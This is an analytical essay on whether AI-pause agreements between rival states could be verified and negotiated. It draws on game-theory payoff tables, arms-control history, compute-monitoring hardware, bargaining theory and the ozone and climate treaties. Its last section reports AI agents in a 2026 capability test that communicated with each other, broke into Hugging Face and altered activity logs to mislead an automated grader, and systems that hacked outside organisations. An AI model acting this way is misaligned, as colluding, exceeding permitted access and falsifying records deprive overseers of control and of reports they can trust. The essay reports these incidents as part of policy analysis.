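The window then shrinks, because a pause in research doesn't stop companies from installing chips. In the model, computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that begins in the second year must make as much progress as one that begins on the first day, but it has more chips.

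| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of cooperation after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. They can keep cooperating only until month 18.9, when the window falls to 6.89 months. An observer comparing their best AI systems would see no warning, because the leader's advantage has not changed since the pause began.

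Changing one feature of the example at a time moves the date.

| Change to the example | Last month of possible cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The agreement also commits both sides to the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cooperation never starts |
| A country needs two months to restart after a warning | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |

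Halving the cost shortens the required window to 3.45 months. Cooperation then lasts until month 31.8, when too little of the planned pause remains for a cheating country to catch up. Doubling it lengthens the required window to 13.79 months, more than the 12 available on the first day.

Matched safety research makes the agreement more valuable. Gan assumes that it reduces the risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 per cent. Cooperation is then worth 2.6, so breaking out is less tempting and both sides will spend more to prevent it. The extra months remain as long as checking the safety work adds no more than 27 per cent to the cost of monitoring.

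The cost of verification matters most when the two sides are nearly equal. If the follower had as many chips as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months. No agreement could start at the original cost, but one could at half that cost, because 4.4 months is more than the 3.45 needed.

### What the dates depend on

These dates are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the rate at which computing power grows, the cost of monitoring, the leader's own 12-month window and all the inputs behind the payoffs. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The model also assumes that every finding is true and public, and doesn't cover repeated renewals of the agreement.

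Another assumption is that being overtaken during the pause is decisive. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the waiting leader, but the leader restarts when the pause ends and still reaches the most advanced level first. The follower therefore benefits from cheating only if it can use its temporary lead, such as for coercion or an attack.

The results also depend on how dangerous a race is. With the scenario's own figures, a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, so a leader that discovered a breakout would prefer to keep waiting, and its threat to restart would not deter anyone. Safety research during the pause makes a race less deadly, so the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months, and cooperation is possible only from then until month 10.4. In a milder version, a race has a 28 per cent chance of catastrophe. The threat works from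 the start, but cooperation is worth so much less that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1. The finding that cheaper monitoring makes agreements last longer is much more reliable than any of the dates.

A cautious government may also want more than deterrence, because at the 32 per cent detection threshold a rival that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Catching 90 per cent of breakouts would take six times as much monitoring on the first day and cost about 5.2, but neither country will pay more than 1.5. The two countries may fail to reach even an affordable agreement, because both racing remains a stable outcome of the game.

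### When inspection is itself a danger

Gan's monitoring costs cover resources such as staff and equipment, but not the secrets that inspectors might learn. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the risk of exposing those secrets is the main obstacle to arms control. They treat the budget for inspections as negligible beside the cost of an arms race or a war. They reason that if inspections exposed nothing but cheating, a state that feared cheating could demand inspections thorough enough to detect it at once. A violation would then leave both sides no worse off than if they had never signed, and they would save the cost of the race in the meantime. A deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Distrust alone therefore doesn't explain why states race, and something must also stop them from letting inspectors in.

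Their answer is that inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use what it learned to attack. A simplified example with the payoffs above shows how these requirements can conflict. Suppose that thorough inspections of a data centre also reveal how to sabotage it, so that an attack is worth 3 + 10*d* to the inspecting state. Deterring a breakout requires a *d* of about 30 per cent, but attacking is then worth 6, more than the 5.7 from keeping the agreement. Attacking is worth less than keeping the agreement only when *d* is below 27 per cent, so no level of inspection works, even if inspections are free. If a new method halves what inspectors learn about sabotage, so that an attack is worth 3 + 5*d*, any *d* between 30 and 54 per cent will support an agreement.

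Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War shows how badly inspections can go when they also threaten a leader's safety. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspections. Inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but a visit would also reveal how his guards protected him. The office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. He had reason to be afraid, since the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took his refusals as evidence that he had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman think the two governments would have reached a deal if inspections had not put Saddam at risk.

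Visibility also helps to explain the Washington Naval Treaty, which Leicht attributes to Britain's shortage of money. Budgets can explain why governments wanted limits, but not why they limited battleships rather than armies or aircraft. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, where spies and journalists could see it. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to bombers, so limits on air forces would have required inspectors. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have shown its French ally how little war material it had left. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of this "bareness of the cupboard" in 1933.

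The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is more encouraging. It banned a class of missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could not track reliably. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they could not accept Soviet inspections on those terms either. In the second round, the United States proposed stationing inspectors at a single factory, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Both sides judged that the new plan would catch enough violations, though it would miss some.

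An AI agreement reached in this way would refute the strong sceptical claim. However, the new design was not the only change, because Soviet political leaders had also concluded that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, which made inspections look less dangerous. Coe and Vaynman cite many documents in which officials worried about exposing secrets, so the conflict clearly matters. But they chose a few important negotiations, which cannot show how often the conflict is the main reason for failure.

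### How AI compares with missiles and battleships

Agreements on AI usually focus on computing power, or compute, because advanced systems need huge amounts of it and large data centres are easier to monitor than data or algorithms, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains. Other governments can find the biggest sites without permission. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 advanced chips. Smaller ones look more like ordinary buildings.

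Seeing a building doesn't show what its chips are doing, and finding out requires more intrusive inspection. The same servers may hold model weights, customers' data and military work, so an inspector checking whether a company is training a forbidden model is likely to come close to all of them. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) adds that states want to limit a technology's military uses without giving up its civilian ones. A ban on large data centres would be easy to check from space, but it would also stop the drug research and office software that run in them.

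Koopmanschap and Barten divide the task into watching declared sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They expect that inspectors can manage declared sites, as a last resort by cutting the power. Tracking new chips is also feasible because so few companies make the most advanced ones. Finding hidden chips is the hardest part. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but it has linked only 15 per cent of them to specific buildings. It was looking for large sites, so a government with spies and tax records could do better. Even so, hundreds of thousands of chips or more have no known owner. The search gets harder as algorithms improve, because a dangerous model needs fewer chips and a violator could use a smaller building with fewer staff.

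### Checks that reveal less

Harack (2026) claims in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI rules credible without making states or companies reveal their secrets. This would address the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. The most ambitious tool is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, which Aarne and Petrie examine in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. A small security chip, called a guarantee processor, sits with the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. It observes the instructions and data passing to and from the AI chip and certifies only agreed facts, such as how much computing a training run used. A foreign government could learn that amount without seeing the model, much as the INF sensor identified a banned missile without showing how the others worked.

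Both governments would then have to trust the guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie note past speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, so a Chinese official might well suspect a hidden flaw in an American design. The two countries could design the device together and justify every choice to each other. If they can't work together, each could supply its own processor, and the device would lock whenever their results differed. Each country could also build its own enclosure, one inside the other. Duplication would add to the cost, but Aarne and Petrie think a rise from, say, 5 to 10 per cent of the AI chip's price would be tolerable.

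Somebody also has to monitor the factories that make the security devices. Aarne and Petrie suggest cameras, staff from each bloc and detailed tests on about one device in a thousand. Such tests would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one compromised device if a factory made 1,000 of them, and about a 30 per cent chance if it made 360. Random testing could therefore deter a country that wanted to equip a secret data centre. It would do little against theft, because stealing a powerful model might take only one compromised device. The approach still reduces intrusion, since foreigners would inspect the factories instead of the data centres where companies and armies use the devices.

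Other designs do not need new AI chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record traffic on the cable between a data centre and the outside world, so that inspectors could later check for undeclared work. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes equipment that engineers could build from standard parts and add to existing data centres. Confidential data would never leave the site, even in encrypted form. Guards and inspectors would still have to make sure that the devices are wired correctly, and the inspectors would need to enter the building to examine cables and seals, but not models.

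A scheme that reveals less also leaves more room for misunderstanding. According to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every technical fault as deliberate cheating. The two sides therefore need to agree on how to investigate an alarm, with the monitored side disclosing more at each step until the cause is clear. A state that wanted to learn its rival's secrets could raise alarms on purpose, so negotiators would have to limit how often either side could demand the later steps.

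### How much is ready

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 mechanisms. Its ratings show that the least intrusive methods for monitoring activity inside a data centre are also the furthest from use. Cloud companies already keep billing records that show who used how many chips. Software can identify AI training from power use and network traffic with 95 per cent accuracy, but only when the operator cooperates. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work, which is the case that matters for a treaty between rivals.

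Chips that measure their own computing still lack working prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years for enough of them to come into use. The total is roughly five and a half to eight years. A government that expects AI to transform society within two or three years would have to rely on inspectors and add-on equipment in the meantime. Older chips would also remain in use, so an agreement would need a register of them and rules for where they could run. Ansari adds that hardware controls depend on only a few companies making advanced chips, which may not remain the case for much longer than the new chips take to develop.

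Some easier checks are closer to being usable. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates methods for checking whether exported chips are where the buyer says they are. An auditor can direct a live video tour of the data centre, which is a relatively established method but also relatively invasive. A newer method measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from trusted servers at known places. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. This method is less invasive because it reveals almost nothing except the chip's location, but it cannot show what the chip is computing.

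*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic about the full task, concluding that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would install special-purpose checking devices and build a shared data centre, inspected by both sides, to analyse the results without exposing private data. The report is much less optimistic about verifying rules on AI in weapons and other mobile devices, where the political barriers are severe.

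*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) found that almost no one was working on the central technical problems of verification in early 2025, because they involve an unusual opponent, a government that can enlist its chip makers, cloud companies and users to deceive inspectors. Funders had granted $4.1 million for flexible hardware guarantees in 2024 and expected to provide another $2–10 million for related hardware in 2025, far less than the £100 million that Britain committed to its AI Safety Institute. Advocates can argue from this that verification is expensive partly because few people have tried to make it cheaper. Sceptics can answer that governments which wanted an agreement would already have paid for the research.

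### What verification leaves unsolved

Verification addresses distrust about what a rival is doing now, and it may also ease some of the domestic opposition that sceptics describe. In the earlier example of data-centre inspections, no number of visits satisfied both the Senate, which feared cheating, and Beijing, which feared spying. Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic disputes over arms control usually come from this conflict between transparency and security. If each visit revealed more about compliance and less about everything else, the Senate might accept fewer visits and Beijing might allow more. This would not sway opponents with other motives, such as companies that would lose money from a pause.

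A state can also leave an agreement openly by expelling the inspectors and starting to race, as any government may do after an election or a change of leader. The other side then knows immediately. In Gan's example, the leading state could restart at once and keep its lead, so open withdrawal is less dangerous than a secret breakout. But it still ends the agreement, and better inspections would not prevent that.

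Hardware might make withdrawal harder. Ansari describes chips with a usage allowance that runs down as they compute and only a new authorisation can restore. If both governments had to approve each renewal, a state that left the agreement would keep its chips but soon be unable to run them. This would enforce the agreement by changing what a state gains from breaking it. However, it would also let a rival switch off part of the country's economy, which few governments would willingly permit. It also depends on some of the least developed hardware.

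Cheap monitoring makes no difference to a party that prefers the race to any agreement. If a government values mutual racing at 6 and restraint at 5.7, it will refuse even free and perfect inspections. A party that gains only a little from restraint will not pay much for monitoring. Unequal prospects also make cheating more tempting to the weaker side. In Gan's main example, each country expects to win half of the strategic control at stake in an open race. If the leader expects 60 per cent, the follower can expect only 40 per cent from either a race or the pause, while a successful breakout would still give it full control. The last possible month then falls from 18.9 to 2.9.

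### Where AI analysis would lower the cost

AI tools could do much of the work of sorting evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes verification as a nascent field and counts AI-based approaches among the promising but neglected ones. Image-recognition systems could search satellite pictures for the cooling equipment that distinguishes a data centre from a warehouse. Other AI tools could compare sales records, building permits and electricity use to find missing chips. AI could also look for weaknesses in a proposed verification device before either country relies on it, and help inspectors tell a faulty sensor from a deliberate violation.

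The effect on an agreement depends on how much of the monitoring cost is analysis. Suppose the share is a fifth and AI makes analysis 80 per cent cheaper. Total costs fall by 16 per cent, and cooperation in Gan's main example lasts until almost month 24 instead of month 18.9. If the share is half, total costs fall by 40 per cent and cooperation lasts until about month 31.8, the same as if all costs had halved. Nobody has measured the real share. Most of the money may go on guards, equipment and specially made chips, which better software would not make much cheaper.

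Inspectors' access also limits verification. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a rule against using AI systems for certain kinds of AI research. Many companies already run classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, on users' prompts and their models' answers. They could fairly easily add forbidden research to what the classifiers catch, but proving to foreign inspectors that the classifiers are running on everything would be very hard, because a company could send its secret work through servers that it never connected to them. A more accurate classifier doesn't solve this, because inspectors still need to trace the cables, count the machines and confirm that none are missing.

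That access needs political consent, which may depend on timing as much as on design. In later work, as summarised by New Books Network, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can create an opening for arms control. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests using export controls to test methods that a later AI agreement might need, which could give engineers practice before such an opening comes. A foreign company that wants American chips has a reason to accept a location check as a condition of sale, but a government has no such reason to admit inspectors to a data centre full of chips it already owns, unless it receives something in return.

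## Whether negotiators are missing deals that better analysis would find

A government that refuses to admit inspectors might admit them in return for chips, money or a concession in another dispute. For that to happen, both sides must stand to gain from the exchange and somebody must think of it.

### When a new option can help

Suppose a pause in AI training would be worth 5 to country A but would leave country B worse off by 2, so B refuses. If A pays B 3, A is ahead by 2 and B by 1. Any payment between 2 and 5 would leave both better off, so adding a payment creates a bargaining range that the pause alone did not have.

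A's government may find it hard to defend a cash payment to a rival, but it can link the pause to another issue. If A would lose 1 by selling advanced chips to B, and B would gain 4, the pause and the sale together leave A with 4 and B with 2. An invention can also help. If engineers found a way for B's companies to keep selling most of their products during a pause, B might lose only 0.5, and a much smaller concession would be enough.

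If the pause would instead cost B 7, no payment works, because A will pay at most 5. Adding the chip sale makes the package worth 1 to the two countries combined, but the chip sale alone is worth 3, so sensible negotiators would agree to the sale and not the pause. A wider search for deals cannot justify a pause that costs one side more than it is worth to the other, unless something changes those values.

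Negotiators can also miss a deal that exists. A treaty with 20 clauses and three possible versions of each has about 3.5 billion possible texts, and perhaps only a few of them suit every party. Negotiators could search them efficiently by computer if they knew what each government would accept. But governments hide this, because a government that reveals the least it would accept will probably not get more.

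### Why a brilliant mediator cannot find every deal

This is the private information that Fearon blames for some wars, and economists have shown that it can also prevent worthwhile trades. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied bargaining between a seller and a potential buyer of an object. Each knows only what the object is worth to himself, either can walk away, and nobody else adds money. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that if the two parties cannot be sure in advance that a trade would benefit both, no procedure can bring about every worthwhile trade and prevent every wasteful one.

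*Optimal information structures in bilateral trade* (Schottmüller, 2023) sets out the standard example, in which the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The value exceeds the cost in half of all cases, by 1/3 on average, so the possible gains from trade average 1/6 per pair. The best procedure that needs no subsidy produces a trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4, which happens in 9/32 of cases (28 per cent). These trades gain 1/2 on average, so the gains average 9/64 per pair. The procedure misses nearly half of the worthwhile trades but achieves about 84 per cent of the possible gains, because the trades it misses are the ones with the least to gain.

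The trades fail because each side can gain by lying. Suppose a mediator asks each side for its figure and, if the buyer's is higher, sets a price halfway between them. If the seller is honest, a buyer whose true value is 0.8 expects to gain 0.16 by reporting 0.8 and 0.21 by reporting 0.53. The lie loses some trades but lowers the price of the others. The seller has the same reason to exaggerate. In the best outcome this procedure allows, a buyer with a value of 0.8 reports about 0.62 and a seller with a cost of 0.6 reports 0.65. The mediator finds no deal, although a trade would have given the two sides a combined gain of 0.2.

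Greater intelligence doesn't solve this, because the mediator knows only what the parties report. It could make honesty their best strategy by charging the buyer only the seller's reported cost and paying the seller the buyer's full reported value, so that neither could get a better price by lying. But in this example the mediator would collect 0.6 and pay out 0.8. Over all possible pairs, it would need an average subsidy of 1/6, which equals the average gain from all worthwhile trades. Without a subsidy, it has to turn down some good deals so that a party who lies risks losing the trade.

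A well-meaning mediator who learns that the buyer would pay 0.8 and the seller would take 0.6 will want to propose 0.7, and parties who expect this have less reason to be honest. In *Bilateral trade with a benevolent intermediary*, Eilat and Pauzner (2021) study a mediator who cannot refuse a deal she believes to be beneficial. She always does worse than the best procedure. With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, she does no better than a take-it-or-leave-it price of 0.5, which captures 75 per cent of the possible gains.

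Eilat and Pauzner mention that a separate institution or a hard-wired machine could stick to the refusals needed to deter lying. An AI mediator running fixed code might therefore do better than a diplomat, partly because it would sometimes withhold a good deal. But two governments that suspected it had withheld one could resume talks without it, and if they expected to, the refusals would no longer deter lying. They would also need to trust whoever built the system. The economist Yamaguchi warns that a mediator who shares one side's interests may make the outcome less efficient.

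The 84 per cent figure applies to this example, not to diplomacy in general. Schottmüller notes that the same bargaining procedure can also settle into patterns that capture much less of the possible gains, or even none. A mediator could still achieve a great deal, without contradicting the theorem, by moving two governments from such a pattern to the best one.

### When the limit does not apply

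The theorem does not apply if both parties are certain to gain. If everyone knows that the buyer's value is above 0.6 and the seller's cost is below 0.4, a price of 0.5 always works and nobody needs to reveal anything. The same would be true of an agreement on AI if both governments were sure that a race would be worse for them than some specified treaty. A forecast that established this would change the payoffs and also solve the bargaining problem.

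Facts that a mediator can check also change the result. The theorem assumes that the parties can say anything they like, and checkable facts leave them less room to bluff. A mediator who knew both values could propose a price between them, as Gottardi and Mezzetti point out in *Shuttle Diplomacy* (2024). A used-car buyer who cannot rely on the seller's assurance can rely on a mechanic's report. In talks on AI, inspectors might be able to confirm how many chips a country has, how long a training run lasted or how a model performed in a safety test. They could not confirm how much a leader fears falling behind, or how much risk he would accept to stay ahead, so the parties could still bluff about these.

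Knowing less about their own interests can also help the parties. Schottmüller calculates that if buyer and seller know their own values only roughly, the best procedure can capture up to 97.5 per cent of the possible gains. A buyer who knows only that his value is fairly high has fewer ways to profit from lying. The drawback is that some trades go ahead even though the object is worth more to the seller than to the buyer.

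Gottardi and Mezzetti show how a mediator could help two sides reach every worthwhile deal if neither knew its own value at the start. In their example, the mediator sets a price of 0.5 and then helps each side learn its value a little at a time. Each side privately finds out whether its value is at either end of the possible range or in between. If neither has found its value, the range shrinks from both ends and the process repeats.

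A buyer who discovers that her value is 0.8 stops the process and buys. The seller has not stopped, so his cost must still be between 0.2 and 0.8, and the trade is worthwhile. A buyer who has not found her value expects it to be 0.5, so she would gain nothing by buying early and does better to wait. She also knows too little to profit from lying.

Governments probably are unsure what a pause in AI would be worth to them, so this result suggests that analysts could help. A trusted panel could study the effects of a pause with both sides and release its findings to each in stages. But the procedure depends on the mediator controlling what the parties learn, and Washington and Beijing have their own intelligence agencies and AI experts. Gottardi and Mezzetti find that it can still work if the parties start with some private information, but they do not claim that it works for governments that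 can investigate everything for themselves.

### What the ozone and climate treaties show about payoffs

Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, explains the different fates of two environmental treaties mainly by what the United States expected to gain and lose from each. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators that thin the ozone layer, which lets through more of the sunlight that causes skin cancer. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited greenhouse gas emissions from richer countries.

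His ozone figures are US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimates, which he takes from *Environment and Statecraft* by Scott Barrett, one of the economists behind the poker-chip experiments. The Kyoto figures rely on work by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. The table shows the expected effects on the United States.

| Effect on the United States | Montreal (billions of 1985 dollars) | Kyoto (billions of 1990 dollars) |
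|---|---|---|
| Benefits of the treaty | 3,575 | 12 |
| Costs of the treaty | 21 | 325 |
| Net effect of the treaty | +3,554 | −313 |
| Net effect of taking the same steps alone | +1,352 | −325 |

The United States would have gained from limiting CFCs even if no other country limited them, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma over ozone. It still had good reason to want a treaty, because other countries would keep increasing their production. The EPA expected the ozone layer to shrink by 50 per cent by 2100 without controls, by 49 per cent if only the United States acted and by 1.2 per cent under the treaty.

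These forecasts could have been far off and still supported the same conclusions. The EPA projected more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165 without controls, and 200,000 if CFC use fell by half. Sunstein accepts that the agency may have wanted to make the treaty look good, and that its figures gave unusually high weight to benefits in the distant future. But even if it overstated the benefits a hundredfold, they would still have exceeded the costs. Kyoto would have broken even for the United States only if Nordhaus and Boyer had understated the American benefits by a factor of about 27.

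Better treaty design could not close that gap. Nordhaus and Boyer put the American cost at $852 billion if countries could not trade emission permits effectively, and at $91 billion if they could trade them worldwide. Permit trading is the kind of option that a good analyst finds, and it cut the estimated cost by almost 90 per cent, but that was still far more than the $12 billion benefit. The benefit was small because the treaty did not limit emissions from China, India and other developing countries, and Nordhaus and Boyer expected it to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. Before the final talks in Kyoto, the Senate had already voted 95–0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2010), American administrations rarely succeed when they try to develop domestic policy through international negotiations,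 as they did with Kyoto.

The Kyoto estimates were much more controversial than the ozone ones. In an early analysis, the Clinton administration expected the average family's energy bill to rise by $70 to $110 a year, while an industry-funded study put the cost at $2,700 per household. Magraw (2008), in a reply to Sunstein, denies that anyone can meaningfully apply cost-benefit analysis to ratifying Kyoto. Sunstein thinks a better climate treaty, with developing countries and worldwide trading, would be in the world's interest. He uses the figures to show how influential people saw the treaty at the time, so his point doesn't depend on their accuracy.

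### How the payoffs came about

Sceptics can cite both treaties as evidence. The United States led the way on the Montreal Protocol, from which it stood to gain, and stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol because it stood to lose. Britain also largely followed its interests, but they led it to the opposite positions. It resisted strict limits on CFCs, which one of its largest companies, Imperial Chemical Industries, produced, and later accepted a Kyoto target of 8 per cent below its 1990 emissions when it was already 5 per cent below.

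The history of ozone research supports the view that a lack of analysis can block agreements. Nobody had a reason to limit CFCs until 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that these chemicals could destroy ozone. News of the danger led American consumers to cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and the government banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Better information did not always strengthen the case for limits. In 1982, American delegates said they would not have banned the sprays if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned. But in 1985, scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40 per cent since 1957, and a large international review the next year warned of further losses if CFC use kept growing.

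Analysis also influenced a decision inside the White House. In 1987, the EPA wanted strict controls and the president's budget office was doubtful. A study by the Council of Economic Advisers found that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded the cost of controls, using either the EPA's or industry's cost estimate. One senior participant called this a major break in the dispute. The case is an imperfect counterexample to the strong sceptical claim, because the United States already supported some international controls and the Senate had voted 80–2 for tougher ones. But the study helped turn a divided administration into the treaty's strongest advocate without officials having to care more about cancer than before.

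The invention of substitutes for CFCs changed what companies stood to gain or lose from a treaty. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, had dismissed the danger as speculation in the 1970s. It backed an international freeze in 1986, after American firms had made progress with safe substitutes. Sunstein thinks public relations probably mattered, as did the chance to sell new products in which American firms had an advantage. Earlier regulation had encouraged the research, since a company that could no longer sell CFCs for spray cans had less to lose from a treaty and more to gain from a replacement. Imperial Chemical Industries later saw the same opportunity, and by 1990 Europe was pressing for complete elimination. Replacing CFCs cost less than the EPA had expected.

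The treaty also changed what countries would gain by joining. Developing countries could increase their use of CFCs for ten years before making cuts, and a fund that began with $400 million helped them pay for the transition. Trade sanctions made it expensive to break the rules, and Kyoto had no comparable sanctions. Barrett puts more weight than Sunstein does on enforcement and on the danger that production would move to countries outside the treaty, which also worried DuPont.

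Sanctions on countries that stay outside an agreement can widen the bargaining range, because a country may then accept terms it would otherwise refuse. Analysts can design such a measure, but someone must be powerful enough to impose it. The United States might threaten to cut smaller countries off from advanced chips, but no country could easily do the same to the United States.

Kyoto also shows that governments can sign a treaty that changes little. Russia agreed to keep its emissions at or below their 1990 level when an economic collapse had already cut them to 70 per cent of that level, and it could expect to earn money by selling its spare permits. Canada promised to cut its emissions by 6 per cent, but by 2003 they were 24 per cent above the 1990 level. A search for terms that every government will sign may therefore find a treaty that requires little of some governments and that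 others do not expect to keep. A useful search would have to predict what governments will do after they sign.

Sunstein warns against drawing general conclusions from only two treaties, and AI differs from both. A country that kept making CFCs might win some sales, but it could not use CFCs to dominate its rivals. A substitute for dangerous AI would have to replace its military and strategic value as well as its commercial value. Engineers might build narrower systems that design medicines or write software without the most dangerous abilities, and companies might accept a ban on more dangerous systems if the narrower ones were profitable enough. But a government that wanted superintelligence for its power would not regard the narrower systems as a substitute.

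### What AI negotiation tools could add

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (2026) describes in more detail the kind of negotiation tools the organisation proposed a year earlier. It lists six, roughly in order of how achievable they are with current technology.

The easiest approach is fast facilitation, in which an AI system privately interviews between 3 and 300 people, maps where they agree and disagree, and proposes a statement or a next step. The participants raise objections, and the system revises its proposal. This could help when useful information is scattered among people who have no strong reason to hide it. For example, officials from twenty countries might all want a common format for reporting AI accidents but not know which version would create legal problems for whom.

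Automated negotiation deals with harder conflicts. Each party tells an AI delegate what it wants, and the delegates bargain through a neutral automated mediator that receives confidential information from each side without passing it on. Forethought accepts that impossibility theorems apply here and that a party will sometimes benefit from misleading the mediator. It hopes that designers can make lying rarely worthwhile, or make it difficult to tell when a lie would help. That difficulty may not last, because a delegate working for one side can calculate the best false figure more accurately than a human negotiator. Better delegates may therefore shrink the gains that a better mediator would otherwise find.

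Forethought says the security needed for high-stakes negotiation does not exist today. It also says nobody has solved the problem of building a delegate that serves its user's real interests rather than merely pleasing the user. It suggests starting with questions such as office temperature, and expects diplomats to adopt the tools more slowly than businesses.

Cheap arbitration could make some deals possible by settling later disputes about them. The parties would agree in advance to let a neutral AI system examine the evidence and decide, with a right of appeal to humans. But commercial arbitration works partly because courts enforce the rulings, and no court could make the United States or China accept one.

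Of these tools, the confidential auditor would do the most to overcome Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit. One party opens its files to an AI system, which answers a few agreed questions for the other party, reports whether it had adequate access, and then deletes the data. The mediator could then work with facts the system had checked instead of claims. Forethought considers this technically difficult because useful versions need very high reliability and an auditor would have to detect a false set of files. The tools closest to use therefore help mainly where information is missing, while those meant for parties with a reason to lie need much more work.

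As evidence for AI mediation, Forethought cites the Habermas Machine (2024), a system that helps people with different opinions find statements they can support, and reports that it provided value to participants. People who discuss a public question usually have little to gain by disguising their views, so this is good evidence that AI can help a group discover what it agrees on, but weak evidence that AI can help rivals divide something they both want.

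A more relevant experiment would pay pairs of people according to the bargains they reach. In one version, the two would have the same interests but different information. In the other, each would have a secret value and could profit by misreporting it. If those values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, an AI mediator would have to capture more than 75 per cent of the possible gains to improve on a fixed price. If it captured more than 84 per cent without a subsidy or any way to check what people told it, the participants must have been more honest than self-interest required. The experimenters could then give each person an AI delegate and see whether the bargaining remained as honest.

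## The AI companies in 2026: shared warnings without a binding pact

In 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI came close to describing the same danger in public. All four supported some form of pacing, and Anthropic and OpenAI delayed some of their own work. Yet by the end of November the four companies had no binding agreement on how fast to develop AI. A lack of forecasts is a poor explanation when the parties publicly describe the same danger, so the year is a test of the sceptical claim that incentives stop rivals from agreeing even when they share a warning.

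### From a dropped pledge to a common warning

In February, Anthropic removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell short. By June, it was discussing a pause that rival companies would coordinate and verify. The company's Anthropic Institute raised the possibility in an essay on recursive self-improvement, the prospect of an AI system that designs and builds its own successor (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). A sceptical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, objects that Anthropic's pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same, so the company would never have to keep it. A company in an assurance game should make this kind of offer, but a company that prefers racing can also make it, without having to slow down, if it expects a rival to refuse.

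In July, OpenAI tested how well an unreleased model could exploit software flaws. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, the AI agents in the test found a way to communicate, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and altered records of their activity to mislead the automated grader. After reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic announced on 30 July that its own systems had hacked three organisations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar disclosures by Meta in August and Google in September. Google's cases dated from May, and the company disclosed them after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*. For about four months, Google's rivals may have had no way to learn of evidence relevant to their own risks.

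*We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, explains how Amodei's view of a slowdown changed. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world and researchers would have had little use for the extra time. He compares doing research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he believed that researchers could learn a great deal about alignment from current models, and that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. This change raises the value of restraint in the payoff tables.

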